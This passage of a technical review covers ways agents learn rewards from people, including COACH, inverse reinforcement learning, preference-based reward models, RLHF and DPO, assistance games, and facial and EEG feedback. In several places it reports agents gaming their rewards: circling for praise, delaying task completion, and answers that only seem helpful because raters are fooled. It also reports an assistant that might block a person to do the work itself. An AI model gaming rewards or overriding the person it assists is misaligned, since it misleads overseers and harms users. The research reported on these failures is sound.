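With $C = 0.8$, one "right" label makes the probability 0.8, two make it 0.94 and three make it 0.985. If the agent also has a designed reward, it works out a second set of probabilities from its own experience, multiplies each action's two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Further praise makes the agent more certain that an action is right, but it isn't a reward the agent can accumulate by going round a loop. Silence leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. But the designer has to supply $C$, and the formula assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent of one another. A trainer who rewards the agent for being anywhere permissible makes the same "mistake" every time. After being praised three times for walking away from the house, an agent with $C = 0.8$ is 98.5% sure that walking away is right.

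*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a related method by Robert Loftin and colleagues, called SABL, which also includes parameters for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. These parameters allow the agent to learn from silence. If a trainer praises nearly every correct action and seldom punishes, silence suggests that the action was wrong. The agent can learn the parameters during training, so part of the rule for interpreting reactions comes from the particular trainer instead of the designer.

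### COACH

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a person's reaction to an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

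For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the reactions to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean reaction | Median reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step in a dog that had been bad and to criticise the same step in the other two groups. Fatigue could explain why feedback becomes rarer during training, as it did with Cobot, but not why it changes from praise to criticism.

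MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which changes as the policy improves. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent always takes the best one, the middle action has an advantage of −1 and deserves criticism, while the best has an advantage of 0 and needs no feedback. This matches how trainers reward a step in the right direction, later insist on something better, and stop giving feedback when the agent has learned the task.

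It also allows a simple algorithm, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $\rho$ its expected return and $d^\pi(s)$ a weight for how often the policy visits state $s$. A standard theorem gives the direction in which to change $\theta$ to increase the return:

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$$

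The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. One can therefore subtract from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ any number that depends only on the state without changing the result. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ turns it into the advantage. In the usual actor-critic algorithms, one component, the actor, chooses the actions, while another, the critic, learns to estimate how much better or worse than expected things went. COACH has no critic and uses the person's feedback $f$ in its place:

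$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning no small change would improve it. Later work on language models uses advantages similarly for each token, or piece of a word, in an answer.

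The derivation also shows that a generous trainer who adds the same amount to every reaction in a given state doesn't change the average update. But this holds only over many reactions, and people give few. If a trainer says "good try" after one failed attempt and never sees the alternatives, the learner becomes more likely to repeat that attempt.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm applied each signal to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to those before them. A +4 applied to actions much further back, so it could reward a whole sequence.

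The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple, such as following a pink ball. For the other two, the trainer had to combine things the robot had already learned. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER and the same trainer, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons during later ones.

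A further test shows why it forgot. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to drive. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. TAMER treats feedback as the value to predict, so a single +1, which was much smaller than the earlier total, lowered the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving. In COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

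The comparison favours COACH more than an independent test might have, because the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately taught in the ways COACH is designed to exploit. The robot results describe what happened but give no success rates. The dog experiment used ordinary participants, and it only roughly supports the idea that people's feedback reflects the advantage. A dog that has always taken the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the advantage of that step is zero, but people clearly criticised it. They seem to have compared the dog with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

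COACH also doesn't solve the problem of trainers who reward the agent for being anywhere it is allowed to be. If steps towards the house and steps away from it earn the same praise, COACH has no basis for favouring either, and TAMER will predict the same reward for both. An agent could still guess that somebody who praises every step on the path wants it to reach the house eventually, but that guess would have to rest on something other than the praise.

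## Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling as the main alternatives (2000–2026)

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person act and infers the goal. A dog's owner, for example, could walk to the house and let the dog work out why, instead of praising its steps. In reward modelling, which companies use to train chatbots, the agent acts and people say which of two attempts they prefer. Both methods replace the designer's reward with a learned one, but somebody still has to assume how people's actions or choices reflect their goals.

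### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for a Markov decision process with an unknown reward. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, watches an expert act optimally, and must find the reward the expert is maximising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses driving as an example. Writing a driving reward by hand would mean deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, whereas recordings of good drivers already reflect such trade-offs. A reward also carries over to a new road better than a list of steering movements does.

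Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose somebody in the five-cell corridor always steps down until they reach the bottom. A reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell explains this, and so does a reward of 2. A reward of −1 for entering the top cell and nothing for the bottom also explains it, because somebody who always steps down never incurs the penalty. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling the reward doesn't change how the agent acts, but confusing "seek the bottom" with "avoid the top" can matter. If the middle cell later gets a side door, a robot that has learned only to avoid the top has no reason to choose the bottom over the door.

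Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards are possible. Let $R$ list the reward of each state, let $P_{1}$ hold the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and let $P_a$ hold those under some other action $a$. The expert's behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every such $a$ and in every state,

$$(P_{1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the states that follow the expert's action to be at least as valuable, on average, as those that follow any other action. A reward of zero in every state always satisfies it.

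Ng and Russell chose among the remaining candidates by preferring rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best one by a wide margin, and by penalising large rewards. In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the margins in the three middle cells add up to 1.17 for a reward of 1 at the bottom and to 1 for a penalty of 1 at the top. The rule therefore favours the reward at the bottom. This seems sensible, but nothing the person did supports that choice.

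Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided having to identify the expert's reward by aiming only to perform as well as the expert. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. An agent that matches the expert's average total for each feature earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But the agent may never find the expert's reward, so it has no good basis for doing better than the expert.

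### Allowing for random mistakes

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and then there may be no useful reward under which their behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used probabilities instead. Of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrated features on average, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preferences of its own. If actions have predictable results, this gives a path $\zeta$ the probability

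$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f_\zeta$ counts the features along the path, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The weights $\theta$ turn these counts into a total reward, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero no longer fits whatever people do, because it predicts that they are equally likely to choose any path.

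Learning adjusts the weights until the model predicts the demonstrated features. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight for motorway goes up. Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the recorded journeys of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the model described each route by 22 features. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, the most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

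These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, which it could do even if its weights differed from what the drivers care about. Still, the approach lasted, and in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call a later version, which better handles actions with uncertain results, the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

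The exponential formula assumes that people's mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. One missed turning therefore has little effect on the estimated reward, but if a driver takes the same bad road every morning out of habit, the estimate will wrongly show a preference for that road.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observation alone can't reveal both people's goals and their habits and biases. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, biases included. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Even a perfect record of what somebody would do in every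 situation therefore rules out no reward. Watching the person in more environments can help to distinguish seeking the bottom of a corridor from avoiding the top, but it doesn't solve this problem.

The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Suppose a commuter wants to get to work quickly but, out of habit, sits in traffic on the main road when a side road would save ten minutes. Other explanations fit equally well:

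- The commuter has no goals and follows a fixed routine. The reward is zero, and the planner ignores it.
- The commuter wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform. The reward is 1 for each of those actions and 0 for any other, and the planner looks only one step ahead.
- The commuter wants to arrive late and is bad at it. This is the original explanation with two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, and these cancel out.

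Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the commuter's behaviour, and "no goals" and "wants exactly this" require almost nothing more. The sensible explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify each bias's strength and when it operates. The explanation that the commuter wants to be late adds only the two minus signs to the sensible one. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favour the empty explanations and doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

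One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language, and their arguments that it is normally long are qualitative. The part of their argument that relies on two minus signs holds up better, because these add little length in any reasonable language.

Another reply is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving machines a minimal set. Some researchers have already built particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, into the model and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Another early attempt used a learned planner that started out noisily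 rational and then adapted to a demonstrator's systematic errors.

One could also treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish how strong the extra assumptions must be, and a few modest ones may be enough for most purposes. It applies to feedback as well as demonstrations, because praising a dog or pressing a reward button is also behaviour, and it fits any goal if the planner is strange enough. The rules that TAMER and COACH use to interpret praise are normative assumptions in this sense.

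### Reward models from comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations, struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and fails when people want a machine to behave differently from how they do. For some tasks, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape, people can't give a demonstration at all, but they can usually tell which of two attempts looks better.

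Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on such judgements. It gives every step a reward $\hat r$. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total rewards of two short clips of behaviour, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}$$

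This logistic formula is the exponential rule for taxi routes applied to a choice between two options. If two clips have total rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. The chance is the same for totals of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and limits any clip's chance to 95%.

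Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to make the person's choices more probable under the formula.

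In these 2017 experiments, the agents were small networks learning from scratch. People judged less than 1% of an agent's experience, and the reward model scored the rest. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the real reward in eight simulated robot tasks. In seven Atari video games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A researcher also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

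Comparisons also stop trainers from praising everything, because a person who has to choose between two clips can't favour both. The reward model therefore doesn't inherit the surplus of praise that made Knox and Stone's agents go round in circles. The formula leaves the zero point open, so the designer has to set it, and Christiano and colleagues made the average reward zero. In a task that can end, setting the zero point so low that every step earns a positive reward again gives the agent a reason to put off finishing.

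People have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed the agent playing poorly, so they included few of the situations that a better player would reach.

### Reward models in chatbots

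With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of training a general assistant. The model first learns from a large body of text, then imitates good answers, and is then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or one of its variants. The comparisons typically concern a single answer at a time. In 2026 developers still train on signals that score whole answers, including the signal that led to ChatGPT's goblins. For mathematics and programming they often use a designed reward instead, because a program can check whether the answer is right.

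Training a separate reward model can be expensive or unstable, so some developers leave it out. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if $\pi$ is more likely than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to give that answer. Training puts the scores of two answers into the logistic formula and adjusts $\pi$ to predict which one people preferred. The language model then serves as its own reward model.

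Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that DPO stores people's preferences in the model's parameters, where nobody can inspect or correct them, or reuse them for another model. They also criticise ordinary RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning for tying the reward too closely to one agent's training. They propose learning a reward from expert data alone, without any agent, so that people can audit and correct it. So far this is mainly a proposal, and it again requires good examples.

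A different objection, from Laidlaw and colleagues, is that the people who compare answers can be fooled, so training may reward answers that only seem helpful. They add that the assistant has little reason to ask what the user meant if each answer has to score well by itself.

### Assistance games

Assistance games address this by making the agent uncertain about the person's reward. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the assistant's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which represents the goal, so the assistant tries to maximise the reward by treating everything the person does as evidence about $\theta$.

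Suppose an assistant has helped build a wall and thinks it equally likely that the user wants the wall at its current height or lower. The user then removes a block from the top. If users do this 40% of the time when a wall is too high, and 2% of the time by accident when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the wall is too high from 50% to 95%, without the user rating anything. In an assistance game, people can also teach on purpose, for instance by opening a cupboard slowly to show a robot where the mugs go. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat this as an inefficient way to put mugs away.

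Earlier studies used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the game Minecraft in which a person has to build a particular house from a plan that only that person can see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points.

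The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure to test possible moves against these predictions. The assistant practises with a simulated person, which was hard to make realistic. Real people finished about 25% of a house in three minutes. Simulated people who maximised the reward finished about 80%, and those who imitated recordings finished about 9%. Combining imitation with planning reached 26% and also predicted people's actions fairly well. The recordings came from only 18 sessions with five people.

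With this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper built 3%. Real participants then built the same house several times with different helpers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when they broke one or two wrong blocks and it then broke the others.

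So a machine can infer a complicated goal from ordinary behaviour, at least in this game, but its training still used a designed reward. The simulation program had the plan of every house and awarded points based on it, so the assistant had to work out which house the person wanted but not what counted as success. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. They haven't tested this, and the judging model would have to be right about what users want.

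The AssistanceZero paper does not compare its method with full RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. To help the standard algorithm, one experiment replaced the shared objective with a reward only for correct blocks the assistant placed itself. The paper warns that such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

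Recent theory concerns how well two such partners can learn to cooperate. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of many rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are already $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies. They give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee, which compares the pair's total reward over $T$ rounds with $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The shortfall grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in this sense unless RP = NP, which, like P = NP, most experts think is false.

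The assistant receives the true reward as a number after every round, so the result is less relevant to interpreting reactions than it may seem. The result also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm that rarely changes its strategy.

### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant can also try to increase a person's control over what happens, without working out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *AvE* because a person's goal is hard to guess when there are many candidates. The usual measure of control, called empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, which is zero if their choices make no difference. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that raising a version of this measure also raises a lower bound on the average reward people achieve, if they look far enough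 ahead and their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are rarely spread so evenly. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant learns to write code for as long as the next piece is predictable and then stop, which leaves the important decisions to the programmer. Participants in an 18-person study preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. However, in the simulations of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), assistants trained to empower their user could reduce a bystander's control.

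### How these methods differ from learning from reactions

| Method | What people provide | When the reward is fixed | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from reactions | Praise, frowns, clicks or messages during use | It can keep changing as long as people react | Reactions reveal satisfaction in a known or learnable way |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Good demonstrations | Usually before the agent starts work | People act nearly optimally, or their mistakes follow a known pattern |
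| Reward model | Comparisons made on request | During training, and usually not changed in use | Choices depend on the difference in reward, plus random error |
| Assistance game | Ordinary behaviour next to the assistant | The estimate of the goal changes in use, but the set of possible goals and the model of the person usually don't | The model of the person is accurate |
| Empowerment | Records of behaviour, without ratings | The designer fixes the objective in advance | More control helps people get what they want |

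Reactions are the easiest feedback to collect, since people produce them anyway, but each one contains little information. A rater comparing two answers has to choose between them, whereas a user sees only one answer and, like most of Cobot's users, may seldom react. People's expectations of the agent also affected their reactions to MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dogs. Comparisons are less sensitive to such expectations, which apply equally to both clips being compared and should largely cancel out.

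A paid rater usually judges on behalf of somebody else. A reward model trained on many raters can be accurate on average and still wrong for a user who likes short answers or can't eat dairy. That user's own reactions are direct evidence of what they want, and they continue after training ends, so they can reveal a change of taste that a fixed reward would miss. Continuing to learn from these reactions also makes the reward less stable, because each update changes how the agent behaves, which affects how people react next.

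Developers can also combine the methods by fitting reward models to ordinary conversations with users instead of commissioned comparisons. Interaction-grounded learning uses neither ratings nor a predefined rule for interpreting people's reactions.

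## Faces, voices and brain signals as feedback (2014–2026)

Praise, button presses and comparisons all take effort, and people get tired of giving them. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, list boredom and fatigue as reasons trainers give less feedback as learning goes on. But people also react to machines without being asked. They scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck, and their brains respond to its mistake even if they do nothing about it.

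A system can turn these reactions into rewards using a rule written by a designer or a reward decoder. Calibration means training the decoder on reactions to events whose correct score is already known.

### Facial reactions

Several earlier systems that learned from faces asked people to teach with their expressions, or assumed that a smile meant approval. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded people without instructing them to react. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, watched an agent drive a taxi around a grid. Each participant gained $6 when the taxi picked up a passenger, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. Poker chips represented the money, and the experimenters added or removed chips after each of three sessions. The experimenters said only that they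 were recording reactions "for research purposes".

The payments gave the observers a reason to want the agent to earn a high programmed reward, so that reward could be used to label their reactions. The agent switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars so that there would be plenty of gains and losses.

To check whether the faces contained enough information, six of the researchers first watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured squares and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. They scored between −0.18 and 0.57 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. Their average was 0.21, and only the best of them did significantly better than guessing, so the information is there but hard to read.

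The decoder works in three steps:

1. A program called OpenFace measures head position and facial movements, such as a raised eyebrow, in each of 30 video frames per second. A further calculation picks out rhythmic head movements, such as nodding.
2. The system condenses these measurements and collects them over a short window that starts at the event.
3. A neural network turns the window into probabilities for the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. During training it also learns to predict seven gestures that the researchers had marked by hand, which improved the results.

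The network receives no information about the taxi or the map, so researchers can try it on another task, but only if they assume that people react to how good or bad an event is and not to what kind of event it is.

To learn the task, the agent considers all six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects and starts by treating them as equally likely. After each event, it multiplies the probability of each assignment by the probability that the network gives to the reward in that assignment. If the taxi hits a roadblock, the observer frowns, and the network gives 20% to +6, 30% to −1 and 50% to −5, the assignments in which a roadblock costs $5 gain the most. A roadblock actually costs $1, but the frown still makes it less likely that roadblocks are the object to aim for, and later events can correct the error. Cui and colleagues tested the method on sessions they had kept back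 from the same 17 people, and guessing would do as well as the resulting rankings only about once in 400 tries.

Smiles were common but followed losses about as often as gains, so counting every smile as praise would have added mostly noise, at least in this game. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically after about a second and a half.

The researchers also trained networks to predict other quantities from the faces, including the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues had found to resemble people's deliberate feedback. None of these networks did better than always guessing the average. Cui and colleagues suspect a technical cause, since the advantage can change at every step while a face looks almost the same from one step to the next. The failure is therefore weak evidence that expressions don't reflect the advantage.

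In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi whose agent used their faces to update the probability of each assignment and drove accordingly. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than random driving would have. In seven, the most probable assignment at the end was one that leads to the best driving, but the agent had become confident of it in only three. Because of the pandemic, Cui and colleagues had to test their friends at home, without paying them or letting them play the game first. The researchers think this made the results worse, although friends may also have been unusually attentive.

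Fourteen of the original observers also watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. For this task the researchers simplified the decoder to distinguish only good from bad, and averaged its output over each movement and across all the observers. The resulting ranking of eight movements agreed fairly well with the rewards the movements had earned (τ = 0.70).

So the decoder carried over to new people on the old task, and to a new task with people it had been trained on, but no test combined new people with a new task. Averaging over 14 observers also removes a lot of noise that would remain for a household robot with one owner. The owner would also be doing something else most of the time, instead of watching the robot in an empty room.

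### Error-related potentials

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice an error, their EEG shows a characteristic pattern, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. This can happen when they make a mistake themselves, watch a machine make one, or give a command that a machine misunderstands. The pattern is often easy to see when averaged over many errors, but a learning robot needs feedback on each action, and a single recording is noisy. Researchers therefore filter the signal, extract the segment after each action, and train a classifier on segments from actions they know were right or wrong.

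In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues used this signal as a robot's only reward. They considered explicit feedback "very demanding and tiresome" to give continuously. Seven people directed a robot with three hand gestures, for left, right and forward, which the robot didn't understand at first. After each gesture, the robot chose a movement and received a reward of 0 if the classifier detected an error potential and 1 otherwise. This is a contextual bandit with the gesture as the context.

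Each person first watched a preprogrammed robot make the wrong movement 11% of the time, and the researchers trained the classifier on recordings from these sessions. Since a classifier that never reported an error would have been right 89% of the time, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on errors and on correct movements. Balanced accuracy was 91% with a simulated robot and 90% with a real one. The real robot learned what the gestures meant, even though people chose their gestures freely and no program had information about which movement was correct. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* reports even better detection, with an average of 97.5% for eight people.

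Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, moved to a harder task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles to a target. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that an observer perceived an error, and the arm received $1 - p$ as an extra reward at each step. The comparison was with two designed rewards. The sparse one counted only success and collisions, and the dense one added a bonus for staying near an ideal path. In the last third of training, the success rates were:

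| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 |
| Sparse plus brain signals | 39% | 0.59 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 |

The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, which can be enough for an agent to learn from. Suppose it recognises both errors and correct actions 70% of the time, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the decoder outputs "correct" and 0 when it outputs "error". A good action then gets an average reward of 0.7, and a bad one gets 0.3. The agent needs more attempts to tell them apart, but it still learns to prefer the good action, as long as the decoder's mistakes don't depend on the action.

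A bigger problem with this experiment is that nobody watched the arm. The brain signals came from an older dataset of 12 people observing a different robot, and the system replayed them during training. To treat a recording as a reaction to the arm, the system has to match it with what the arm has just done, and the paper doesn't explain how. Kim, Shin and Lee attribute the longer paths to people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles, but the people in the dataset never saw these obstacles, so they can't have expressed a preference about them. The study shows how such a noisy signal might be used in training, but the earlier gesture experiment is much better evidence that a person's brain can supply the reward.

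The designer also has to decide how much weight to give the signal. In the same study, the largest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), replaced $1 - p$ with $0.5 - p$, so that a likely error now gave the arm a negative reward. (With $1 - p$ every step adds a little reward, so the arm may again gain by putting off finishing.) Here a weight of 0.3 worked best, with 37% success against 22% for the sparse reward alone, and at 0.5 success fell to 14%. The arm trained with the largest weight had the fewest collisions on average, apparently because it had become too cautious to finish the task. The weights in the two studies aren't directly comparable, since the formula and the training differed. But both studies found the best weight by measuring success at the task, which requires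 the kind of standard that the brain signals were meant to replace.

### Does calibration last?

Calibrating a decoder for every user takes time. Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG*, tested whether it could be done just once, with 25 stroke patients on two days about a month apart. After trying to move a hand or foot, the patients saw a tick or a cross. The patients believed the symbol depended on their brain signals, but it was random. The researchers trained two kinds of decoder, a neural network and a simpler linear method, to tell from the EEG which symbol a patient had seen, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

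| Training data | Neural network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same day | 90% | 69% |
| Same person, other day | 62–63% | 68% |
| Other people | 61–66% | 67–72% |

The network lost most of its advantage over guessing when either the day or the person changed. The linear method lost nothing, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with. Such a large drop suggests that the network had learned peculiarities of one recording session. On average, the brain response to a cross differed only slightly from the response to a tick. Patients whose signals were easy to decode on the first day didn't tend to have signals that were easy to decode on the second.

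When errors are rare, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 65% can mean that most of the robot's punishments are for correct actions. Suppose a fifth of the robot's actions are errors. If the decoder is 90% accurate on both errors and correct actions, 69% of the actions it flags are errors. At 65% accuracy, only 32% are.

Stroke may make the signals more variable, so healthy users could do better. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* describes an early attempt in which a decoder trained on three people reached 70% on a fourth, compared with 76% for the baseline. In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) tested decoders on eight kinds of brain response, always with people who weren't in the training data. Their method compares each recording with typical waveforms from other people, so one can see why it reached a decision. It came within 0.025 of the best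 competitor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the methods was calibrated to the individual user, so the test doesn't measure how much calibration would help. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, concludes that decoding new people's signals "remains a fundamental challenge".

There is less evidence for faces. The live taxi test suggests that a decoder can work on strangers, but Cui and colleagues expect training on each individual to work better, and they didn't test whether a decoder still works on the same person months later. Calibration also needs a task whose correct reward is already known, such as a taxi game with a price list. Alternatively, a system can learn what a signal means during use, without calibration.

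### A talking robot in a shopping mall

A designer can avoid calibration by choosing a signal whose meaning seems obvious. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, compared three such choices. For 12 days they ran a small talking robot that gave directions and chatted with visitors in a Japanese shopping mall. It could speak slowly, normally or fast, and its answers could be concise or detailed, which makes six settings. It learned which to use from one of three rewards, each of which was either 1 or 0:

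- The visitor rated the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 on a tablet.
- The conversation ended with a goodbye or a thank-you.
- The visitor and the robot each spoke at least twice.

The rating is ordinary evaluative feedback, and the other two are implicit. Three of the researchers watched the robot's video feed and decided by majority vote whether a conversation had met the implicit criteria, so people still had to interpret the implicit feedback.

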